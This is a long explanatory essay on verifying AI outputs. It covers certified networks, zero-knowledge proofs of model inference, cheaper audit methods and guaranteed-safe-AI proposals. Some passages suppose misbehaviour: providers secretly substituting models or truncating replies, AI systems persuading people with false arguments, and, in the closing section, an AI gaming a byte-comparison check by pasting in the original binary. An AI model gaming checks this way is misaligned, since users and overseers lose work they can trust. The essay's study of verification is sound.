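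- "fast-math" options that regroup sums in lower precision
- Winograd or FFT convolution, which are faster ways to compute certain layers but produce different intermediate values

In 16-bit arithmetic, the shortest-path network on the same chain is wrong from the first link. It needs to store 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, but at that size the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats can represent only even numbers.

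### Thirty new specifications

The researchers also generated 30 new specifications with random details, so that Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't have memorized the answers. The model wrote a network for each, without running it before submission. The researchers certified 25 of the 30 networks as exact: all ten checksums, all ten routing tables and all five calendars.

The other five were tax schedules. Their networks were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million, but none was exact to the cent. These networks use weights such as 0.01, which can't be represented exactly in binary. Invoices with VAT could have the same problem, since 20% has no exact binary representation either.

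An open model with 27 billion parameters wrote 23 acceptable networks out of 30, or 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code. Claude wrote 30 under the same scoring rule, which allowed errors of up to $1 in the tax networks. All the specifications came from four familiar types of task, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would succeed with an unfamiliar rule.

### Why not use ordinary code?

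A short program can do the same job as a certified network, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that for a rule on its own, "the program itself is simpler". They see a use for certified networks where a network has to be deployed, such as on a chip built only for networks or in a model that combines learned and exact parts. Another use is in research, where Lindner and colleagues compile programs into networks so that people who study networks can test their methods on one whose workings they already know.

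Writing a network's weights directly can make it compute a rule that it fails to learn through training. A network with the same structure as the written Luhn network did no better than a coin toss after training on more than 10 million examples. The comparison favors the written network, because its author could read the rule. Training isn't always worse, though, since one trained network learned to check Sudoku grids perfectly.

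Mohsenvand answers that an outside tool is exact but moves the calculation out of the model. With Sketchpad, the model works out each column itself, which would matter to someone who wants the model to do the arithmetic. But the runtime is a few hundred lines of ordinary code that someone has to trust, and a program that can lay out a sum in columns could also add them. Each step takes the model about a tenth of a second, so the invoice would take more than a second, which is very slow for one addition and one subtraction.

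The objection seems right for the invoice, because certifying a network requires correct answers to compare against, and an ordinary program supplies those for arithmetic. *Spec2Weights* also warns that a network could be certified against an outdated tax schedule as readily as against a current one.

### Why this doesn't certify a general-purpose model

Exhaustive checking is practical only when there are few possible inputs. Sketchpad meets this condition because the model receives three cells at a time, but in a conversation the same model can receive any text. Its vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^21 possible four-token texts. Trying them all at the speed of the laptop check would take about ten trillion years.

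Shorter proofs would need a detailed and accurate explanation of the model. Gross and colleagues studied networks with a single attention layer, and unexplained parts of the models still made the guarantee much weaker. They call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. *Spec2Weights* doesn't certify any transformers.

A general-purpose model also has no complete specification. Nobody has a formula for the right reply to every email, as they do for sums like 5 + 6, so a proof would have nothing to compare the reply with.

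A large model can still contain a certified procedure, as Sketchpad's conversation version does, but the certificate doesn't cover the model's other abilities. That version passed all 2,446 views, but it solved 49.1% of 1,069 new grade-school word problems, compared with 54.9% for the original model. It did worse both when it used the sheet and when it didn't, which suggests that the problem was its reasoning rather than its arithmetic.

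Sketchpad's certificate contains hashes of the model files. A user who runs the model can check the files on the device against these hashes, but a customer of an online service can't see which files the provider loaded.

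## Proving to a distant party that the computation ran

A customer who sends an invoice to an online AI service gets back only text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the customer can't tell from this text which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, or whether the provider cut the reply short. These doubts are greatest in decentralized networks. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) points out that anyone with spare hardware can sell answers there, often without strict vetting.

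A proof of execution is cryptographic evidence that a specified program, run on specified inputs, gave a specified output. Unlike a signed receipt, it can convince a user who doesn't trust the server.

How much work a proof takes depends on which program the server has to prove it ran. The formula A + B − C takes one addition and one subtraction. A language model with 32.5 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for every token, or about 130 trillion for a text of 4,096 tokens. Both proofs use the same components, which are easier to see in the proof for the formula.

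### The formula modulo a prime

The server, or prover, first writes the computation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime p, so that only remainders on division by p matter. For the invoice formula, with s for the intermediate sum and y for the total, the equations are:

s − (A + B) = 0 (mod p)

y − (s − C) = 0 (mod p)

Working with remainders keeps every number small, but some wrong totals pass the check. Take p = 97, A = 60, B = 50 and C = 3. The total is 107, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 97, so a prover who reports 10 as the total satisfies both equations.

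The remedy is to also prove a range for each number. If A, B, C and y all lie between 0 and 48, then A + B − C − y lies between −96 and 96. The only multiple of 97 in that range is 0, so the total must be right in ordinary arithmetic too. A limit of 49 would be too loose, because 49 + 49 − 1 is 97 and a reported total of 0 would pass.

Real systems use larger primes. Solberg's system, also called Sable, uses 2,130,706,433. No amount on the invoice exceeds a billion cents and the discount is at most A + B, so the true total is between 0 and 2 billion cents, which is slightly less than the prime. If the proof restricts the reported total to the same range, the two totals can't differ by a nonzero multiple of the prime.

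Language models need such bounds throughout, because a single sum inside the model can add 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers and reach about a quarter of the prime. In one of Solberg's tests, a forged value that relied on wrap-around changed every token a small model generated. The verifier rejected the forgery but would have accepted it if one condition had been looser.

### Committing to the inputs

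The equations don't show which numbers went into them, so the prover also uses a commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data. The prover can't change the data afterwards, but can open the commitment at chosen positions.

A Merkle tree is a common way to build a commitment. To commit to eight weights, the prover hashes each weight, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. To open one weight, the prover reveals it with three other hashes, and the verifier recomputes the final hash. Opening one of eight million weights takes 23 other hashes.

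The user needs to get the commitment to the model from somewhere other than the server, because the server could otherwise commit to a cheaper model and truthfully prove that it ran that one. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files.

### A sumcheck on the invoice

Most of a neural network's work consists of adding up products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm such a sum with very little arithmetic. It works on the invoice formula too, because A + B − C is

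1 × A + 1 × B + (−1) × C + 0 × 0

Take A = 20, B = 15 and C = 5, so that the total is 30, and keep p = 97. The four products get the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two polynomials give the factors at each label (x, z):

w(x, z) = 1 − 2x + xz

v(x, z) = 20 − 15x − 5z

For example, the label (1, 0) gives w = −1 and v = 5, which is the discount with its sign. The prover claims that w × v, added up over the four labels, is 30. The check takes two rounds:

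1. The prover adds up over z only and sends the result, 35 − 85x + 45x². The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 35 and −5, and confirms that they add up to 30. It then picks a random value, say x = 2, where the polynomial is 45.
2. With x fixed at 2, the prover sends 30 − 5z − 10z². The verifier gets 30 at z = 0 and 15 at z = 1, which add up to 45. It picks another random value, say z = 3, where the polynomial is −75.

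Finally, the verifier works out w(2, 3) × v(2, 3) = 3 × (−25) = −75 and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 31 instead. The first polynomial then has to add up to 31, so the prover might send 35 − 84x + 45x². At x = 2 this is 47, not 45, so the second polynomial has to add up to 47, which is also a false sum. The prover sends 30 − 3z − 10z², which meets that requirement. At z = 3 this gives −69, but the verifier computes −75 and rejects the claim.

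The prover escapes only if a random value falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2/97 per round and 4/97, or about 4%, overall. With n rounds, degree d and q possible random values, the bound is

nd / q

Sable picks from about 2^124 values. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms, and the bound at degree 3 is then below 2^−117. The verifier's work stays small, but the prover must still go through all the terms. In a real proof, the prover opens v from the commitment, so the verifier doesn't compute it.

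A user who wants to check the proof later can't send random values to the server while it builds the proof. The server instead derives each value by hashing everything in the proof so far, so it can't predict the value before fixing its message. It can still try again with a different message, and the chance that a false proof passes grows in proportion to the number of hashes tried. Solberg puts that chance at 2^−103 for one try, so even after 2^60 tries it is about one in nine trillion.

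### Tables for everything else

Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which take many additions and multiplications to express. For these functions, the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in a fixed table of correct pairs. The same method can check that a value is within a range, using a table of the permitted values.

Suppose the table lists the numbers from 0 to 48, and the prover used 20 once and 15 twice. For a random number r, the verifier checks that

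1/(r − 20) + 1/(r − 15) + 1/(r − 15) = 1/(r − 20) + 2/(r − 15)

The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, weighted by the number of times the prover used it. If the prover had used 60, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(r − 60), and the two sides would differ except at a few unlucky values of r.

The wrap-around error can also occur here. If the prover uses the forbidden value 60 exactly 97 times, its terms add up to 97/(r − 60), which is 0 modulo 97, so the check does not detect it. Sable makes about 720 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, far more than its prime, so it splits them into groups of at most about a billion.

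### What zero knowledge adds

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. A supplier can use such a proof to avoid revealing a discount, but it can't hide what the buyer can work out from the public figures. A buyer who knows the goods total, the delivery charge and the final total can find the discount by subtraction, so the supplier would have to hide at least one of those as well.

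The supplier also has to commit to the discount before computing the total, for example in the contract. Otherwise it could pick whatever discount fits the total it wants to charge, and the proof would still be valid. The commitment should include a random number. If it were a plain hash of the discount, the buyer could hash every possible amount and look for a match.

Model providers usually want to keep their weights secret. Sable doesn't hide them, because each proof reveals a small random part of the committed data. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, which rules the system out for closed models. A batch proof also reveals all of its prompts to anyone who checks it.

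### What it costs to prove a whole model

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators published FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This would expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the reply. The post adds that the proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead, and Xia and colleagues collect figures for other systems.

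| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – |
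| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 110 | 18.78 MB | 17 s |

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Sable proves a pass over 4,096 tokens of a larger model in 92.5 seconds. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, but some of that speedup comes from newer hardware, and zkLLM also hides the weights. DeepProve proves whole generated texts, but its models are tiny.

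FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve's speed can also mislead because, according to Solberg, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but by default checks only the token that follows. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof, by contrast, checks every generated token.

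The overhead also depends on which software is used as the baseline. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own software, but about 90 times as long as with SGLang, a faster serving program that uses 8-bit floating point. For one of the mixture-of-experts models, the figure is only 17, mainly because Solberg's software generates that model's text slowly. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per GPU, or 94 under the heaviest load tested. The two systems' overheads are therefore in the same range when measured against fast serving software.

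At a GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. For 100,000 requests of that length, a firm would pay about $6,400 and need one GPU for 107 days. Longer texts take longer to prove per token once attention accounts for most of the work, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. One text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds to prove, compared with 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens in a single proof.

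Proving is slow partly because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, about 600 billion of them for the 16,384-token text. They don't fit in memory, so Sable works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values instead of storing them. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips are built for low-precision multiplication, while proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime.

By comparison, a proof of the invoice formula needs two equations and a few range checks, and it is worth making only if some inputs are private.

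### Can the user trust the verifier?

Deployed proof systems have had soundness flaws, so the verifier's code and the protocol it implements belong in the trusted base. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference. Pogorelec reports that the two gave the same result on every test proof.

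Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand. The prover hasn't been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false statement pass, because the verifier would reject the proof, but it could leak the weights that the proof is meant to hide.

### Why the model has to use whole numbers

A proof shows that exact equations hold, but ordinary inference doesn't always give the same result for the same input. The order of its floating-point additions depends on the software and on how many requests the server processes together. Changing the order usually changes the token scores only slightly. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change can affect which one the model picks, and every later token may then change.

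Sable avoids this by replacing the model with an exact integer version. Its weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and its definition specifies every rounding step. The proof covers only this version, so the provider has to serve it to customers instead of the original.

Solberg measured how much this reduces Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

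| Version | Increase in perplexity | Same next token as original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit floating point | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The loss on the two tests is small, but the model would pick a different next token at about one position in seven. Its behavior can change too. The integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of 1,319 GSM8K answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. FlashProve's integer model picked a different token from the 16-bit version at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

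More precision would recover some of the accuracy. About a third of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B comes from storing the attention queries and keys in 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would make proving 30% slower at 4,096 tokens and 68% slower at 16,384.

Running the integer version is less of a problem. With one request at a time, Solberg's software generates text slightly faster than the 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 requests, it reaches 79% of that version's speed, though it takes 2.7 times as long to read the prompts.

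### Closing the server's loopholes

A server can cheat even when the proof is exact if the statement being proved omits a requirement. Suppose the model writes "€1,500.05" and the server cuts the reply after "€1,500". The model chose every remaining token, so a proof of the token choices alone would still be valid. Sable's statement therefore includes a stopping rule that requires a reply to end at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. FlashProve accepts the cut reply as a complete, shorter one.

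The server could also add a hidden instruction before the customer's prompt, such as one to leave out delivery charges. To detect this, the customer needs to see the full sequence of tokens that the proof covers.

Many services pick tokens partly at random, so a server could try several random choices and keep the reply it prefers. Sable derives these choices from a random number that the customer supplies. A server could still refuse to answer until it receives a number that suits it, so Solberg suggests counting refusals for each prompt.

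Some refusals could be genuine, because the integer model is undefined if an internal value becomes too large. In Solberg's tests, this never happened in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the weights might still find an input that triggers it.

### Cheaper evidence and what it asks the user to trust

Other methods are much cheaper than a cryptographic proof, but they require more trust.

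| Method | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The published commitment, the verifier and the security of the cryptography |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker and its protection against the provider |
| Re-execution with disputes | At least one honest party who reruns the computation |
| Sampled checks | That repeated checks will eventually expose a cheating provider |
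| Activation fingerprints | A checker with the weights, and a tolerance too narrow to exploit |

Secure hardware runs a program in an isolated part of a chip, which signs a statement of what it loaded. This adds little overhead. However, noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's description of this feature on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the guarantee. Because the provider usually has physical access to the machine, that is a significant gap if the user distrusts the provider. According to noze, providers can show only a log in production today, and Amazon's Bedrock service leaves request logging off by default.

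With re-execution, other parties run the same computation and object if they get a different result. To settle a dispute, the two sides can compare their records at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where the records first differ, and so on. For a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first disputed step, and a referee checks only that step.

Checking a finished reply is faster than generating it, because a model that already has the text can process all the tokens in one pass. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a scheme that reruns inference with about 1% of the original compute, assuming at least one verifier is honest. Non-determinism is a problem here too, because two honest parties can get different tokens. They have to fix the order of every addition or accept small differences.

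*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the server commits to a record of the whole run and then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but a single check may miss a false run. If each check had a 1% chance of detecting a cheaper model, about 300 independently checked requests would give a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. The method is therefore useful against a provider who cheats all the time, but gives little assurance to a customer checking one invoice. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, also combines commitments with audits, and lets the provider keep serving the model on GPUs as usual.

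Activation fingerprints are short summaries of the numbers inside the model during a run. A checker with the same weights recomputes those numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. Because the comparison has to allow for floating-point differences, it can show that the provider probably ran the right model, but not that every token is exactly right. A provider who knows the tolerance might find a change small enough to pass the check.

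### A valid proof of a wrong sum

None of these methods tests whether the model's answer is correct. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gets 88.0% of the GSM8K problems right, so about 158 of its 1,319 answers are wrong. If the server ran the model faithfully, a proof would pass for any of those wrong answers, or for an invoice total based on a misread delivery charge.

Such a proof supports only a weak version of the run claim, because it shows that the stated model produced the text but not that the model computed A + B − C along the way. Having the model call a calculator doesn't solve this by itself, because the result comes back as more input text, which a proof of the model's run takes as given. The calculation needs its own proof, or the user can redo it.

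A provider could in principle combine a proof of execution with a network certified to compute exactly, such as Sketchpad. The certificate would show that the network gets every column right, and the proof would show that the server ran that network. Mohsenvand certified a floating-point model, so someone would first have to recheck all 2,446 views on an integer version. The proof would also have to cover the runtime that lays out the columns. For an invoice total, proving the two equations for A + B − C takes far less computation. Given range bounds and the right inputs, a wrong total would fail verification.

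## Which AI outputs can be checked like a formula

An invoice total is easy to verify because A + B − C defines exactly what it must be. Most of what people ask of AI systems has no such definition. To see how closely an output resembles the invoice total, a user can ask about three things:

- Specification: can someone write down, before seeing the output, a precise condition that the output meets only if it is what the user wants?
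- Checker: can a program or a person test that condition for much less than the task costs, or at a cost too small to matter?
- Inputs: does the checker get true inputs, from a source the AI system can't alter?

Zhang and colleagues count a question to the model as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. Asking the model to explain itself therefore doesn't count as a check.

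| Output | Specification | Checker | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt program | Same bytes, or same behavior | Comparing bytes takes moments | The user holds the original |
| Payroll run | Tax law and contracts | Recomputing is cheap | Timesheets may be false |
| Medical recommendation | For some parts, such as the dose | For the same parts | Patient notes are often incomplete |
| Research proposal | None | Expert opinion, or doing the research | Rarely the main problem |

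### A rebuilt program

Suppose a company has lost the source code of an old program and has only the binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. It asks an AI system to write new source code. Under the strictest specification, the new code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the binary when using the original compiler and settings. Comparing the bytes takes moments, even though rebuilding the code may take months.

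The comparison also rejects good code, because two programs can behave identically and still compile to different bytes. A looser specification requires only the same output for every input. Testing can't establish this for most programs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. The alternative is a formal proof that the two programs are equivalent.

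*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the similar task of translating a program from C into Rust. Its specification requires the translation to be equivalent to the original and free of certain kinds of security flaw. These requirements conflict if the original has such a flaw, so someone has to decide which behavior the translation should preserve.

### A payroll run

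A payroll run is a long list of formulas. If someone works 38 hours at €20 an hour, the pay before deductions is €760, and tax law and the contract determine the rest. A second program can recompute every payslip in seconds. The rules are much longer than A + B − C, so experts have to review that program, but only when the rules change.

Comparing the two programs' results doesn't catch wrong inputs. If the timesheet shows 48 hours instead of 38, both programs will return €960. Both will also calculate pay for an employee who doesn't exist if the staff list includes one. To catch these errors, the firm has to compare the timesheets with, for example, shift plans or door records, and the staff list with signed contracts.

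### A medical recommendation

Some parts of a medical recommendation are formulas. A program can recompute how fast a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, compare the dose with the maximum for that rate, and look up the drug in the patient's list of allergies.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the specification that a medical AI system should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. This is a reasonable goal, but no program can use it to test a recommendation, such as whether the patient should take the drug at all. The outcome doesn't settle the matter either, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and nobody sees what another treatment would have done. A clinical trial can show that a treatment works better on average, which supports a general rule but not necessarily the choice for one person. That choice also depends on what the patient wants, such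 as a longer life or fewer side effects.

It therefore makes sense to split the recommendation. Software can check the dose, allergies and drug interactions, while the doctor and the patient judge the rest.

### A research proposal

Nobody has a formula for whether a research project is worth doing. The nearest substitute is the opinion of experts, and they often disagree.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion, not much better than chance, and 68% afterwards for the judgments they felt confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores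 differed by at least two points, for which estimated agreement was 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, this figure could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done no better than chance. It scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it.

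Newer models did no better in a rerun reported in Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), where two scored near chance and one scored below it. These results may understate what people and models can do. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

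Another way to check a proposal is to carry it out. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. The models set a success threshold for each experiment in advance, and a separate system then attempted all of the experiments. Checking whether a result passes a set threshold is about as easy as checking a sum.

Whether the experiment was worth running is still a matter of opinion. Three models acting as auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. They judged that 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The proposing models' first choices matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that these choices were better than picking whichever experiment the model had written first.

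*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with a reference set of papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. This could mislead a reviewer in a hurry, because presentation is the easiest part to judge.

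### Demanding proofs from powerful AI

Some researchers want to require formal proofs from AI systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write the safety requirements and that AI systems write programs with proofs that the programs meet them. Secure hardware would check each proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. The proposal would extend the requirement to drones, chip factories and machines that synthesize DNA.

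Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest point is that a user can check a proof without trusting its author. A very capable AI system might persuade people with a false argument, but it can't make a sound proof checker accept one. The checker can also be small. They cite a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. Checkers can have bugs, as happened with Lean's kernel in 2026, but running several independent checkers makes those bugs much harder to exploit.

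They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. But a property can be true even if nobody can find a proof, because the shortest one may be too long. The theorem also applies only to a formal description of a system, so a proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit something missing from the description.

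Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, developed the idea into a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

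Checking the invoice requires no world model, because its specification relates the output only to the inputs. The same is true of a rule that a dose must be 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. But a rule that the dose must not harm the patient is about consequences, so checking it requires a model of the patient's body.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept verifiers that give less than a complete proof, and rank them from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Standard test suites are at level 2. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the range of possible situations the tests have covered.

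### Properties without a formula

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, names Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that the properties people care about most are hard to define. For example, a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so examining the photograph alone won't reveal whether it is misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that defining it precisely would require a very detailed world model. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety have to formalize what a system should do, too. That is true, but the specification matters more for a guarantee than for a rough training objective, because people will rely on the guarantee without looking further.

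A better approach is to verify properties that people can define. Tegmark and Omohundro point to computer security, where a specification can require that nobody gains access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can have a clear specification even if its parts don't. For example, a rule can require a self-driving car not to hit pedestrians, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels.

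AI systems could also help people write specifications by finding cases where two drafts give different results. For example, two drafts of an overtime rule might differ only for someone who works on a public holiday. A manager who sees that case can easily choose between them.

It is unclear how much useful work can be checked this way. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as suitable for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would specify that a system must not do this, and what share of economically valuable work would be left if such systems were limited to tasks with formal checks. The payroll calculations and the rebuilding of the old program could be checked formally, but most of the medical recommendation and the research proposal could not.

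### A model of the world is not the world

Dickson also points out that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world where the danger is. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the software but not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

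Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The system then stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

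(1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε, which brings back Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. This seems right, and it is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee.

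They also argue that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous. This reply is less convincing because a guarantee has to cover every plan, not just the one that an attacker needs to work.

The disagreement is clearest over DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to operate only if given a proof of safety. Dickson answers that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Comparing an order with a list of known pathogens is much like checking a formula, but the list won't include a virus that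 nobody has seen.

### False inputs

Even a perfect world model needs accurate data about the situation it describes. Dickson illustrates how much data this can require with a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the problems still to solve. Because someone could hack a camera and alter its video, they suggest comparing several sensors and digitally signing their readings. This makes false data harder to produce, but a signature shows only which device recorded a value, not whether the value is true.

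Dickson also asked how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. For a DNA synthesizer, that would require inspecting its circuits in detail. Dickson thought it impossible to be sure that a proof matches a chatbot accessed over the internet. Proofs of execution have since made this partly possible, though they don't show that the model is safe.

### What has been built since

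Most of the progress has been in verifying software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems' success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In the harder task he calls "vericoding," a person writes only the specification and the AI system writes the program and the proof. Success rates at vericoding were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. In 2026, Claude models added con-leche, the verified proof checker for Lean.

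Hatfield-Dodds notes that networks with billions of weights are far too large for verification tools. These vericoding results weaken that objection, because the tools verify the programs that a network writes rather than the network itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports this use of AI but doubts that ordinary programs will ever match neural networks at the tasks networks do best. There is also little to stop someone from repeatedly asking a safe tool which action to take next and having a robot carry out each answer.

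The progress also fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs more than with world models and specifications. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell drugs without them. Such a law would require bounds on effects in the world, which the verified programs described here don't provide.

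### Proof-carrying output

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to individual answers. In their framework, called proof-carrying output, an authority publishes a rule φ that a program can always evaluate. An output y complies with the rule for signed inputs x if

φ(x, y) = 1

For the payroll run, x could be the signed timesheets and contracts, y the payslips, and φ the tax authority's rules for deductions. The process would then be:

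1. The AI system returns the payslips with a formal proof that they comply with the rules.
2. The employer has an independent proof checker confirm the proof.
3. Before paying anyone, the employer commits to the request, the rules, the payslips, the proof, the checker's version and the time in a ledger that allows additions but no changes.
4. If there is an audit, the employer reveals the proof.

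The main addition to an ordinary formal proof is the commitment, which prevents an employer from later swapping the payslips or claiming to have used another version of the rules. To check the deductions alone, the tax authority could recompute them, so the benefit is a reliable record of what the employer relied on and when. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

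The rule can cover every employee on a given list, or a car's movements over a fixed period, but not an unlimited number of cases. Free-form prose is out of scope, which excludes the written reasoning in a medical recommendation and nearly all of a research proposal. The authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification are also out of scope. If a manager signs a timesheet with 48 hours instead of 38, the ledger will permanently hold a valid proof of the wrong payslip.

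### Passing the check without doing the task

If a specification captures everything the user wants and the checker is sound, an AI system can pass only by producing what the user wants. For example, only the right total satisfies y = A + B − C. If the specification leaves something out, a system strongly optimized to pass may produce an output that meets the specification but isn't what the user wants. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

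The rebuilt program has such a gap. An AI system could paste the original bytes into a source file as one large block of data. The file would compile to an identical binary and pass the comparison, but the company wanted code that people could read and edit, and this wouldn't provide it. The company can forbid blocks like this, but someone will still have to read part of the code to see whether it is usable.

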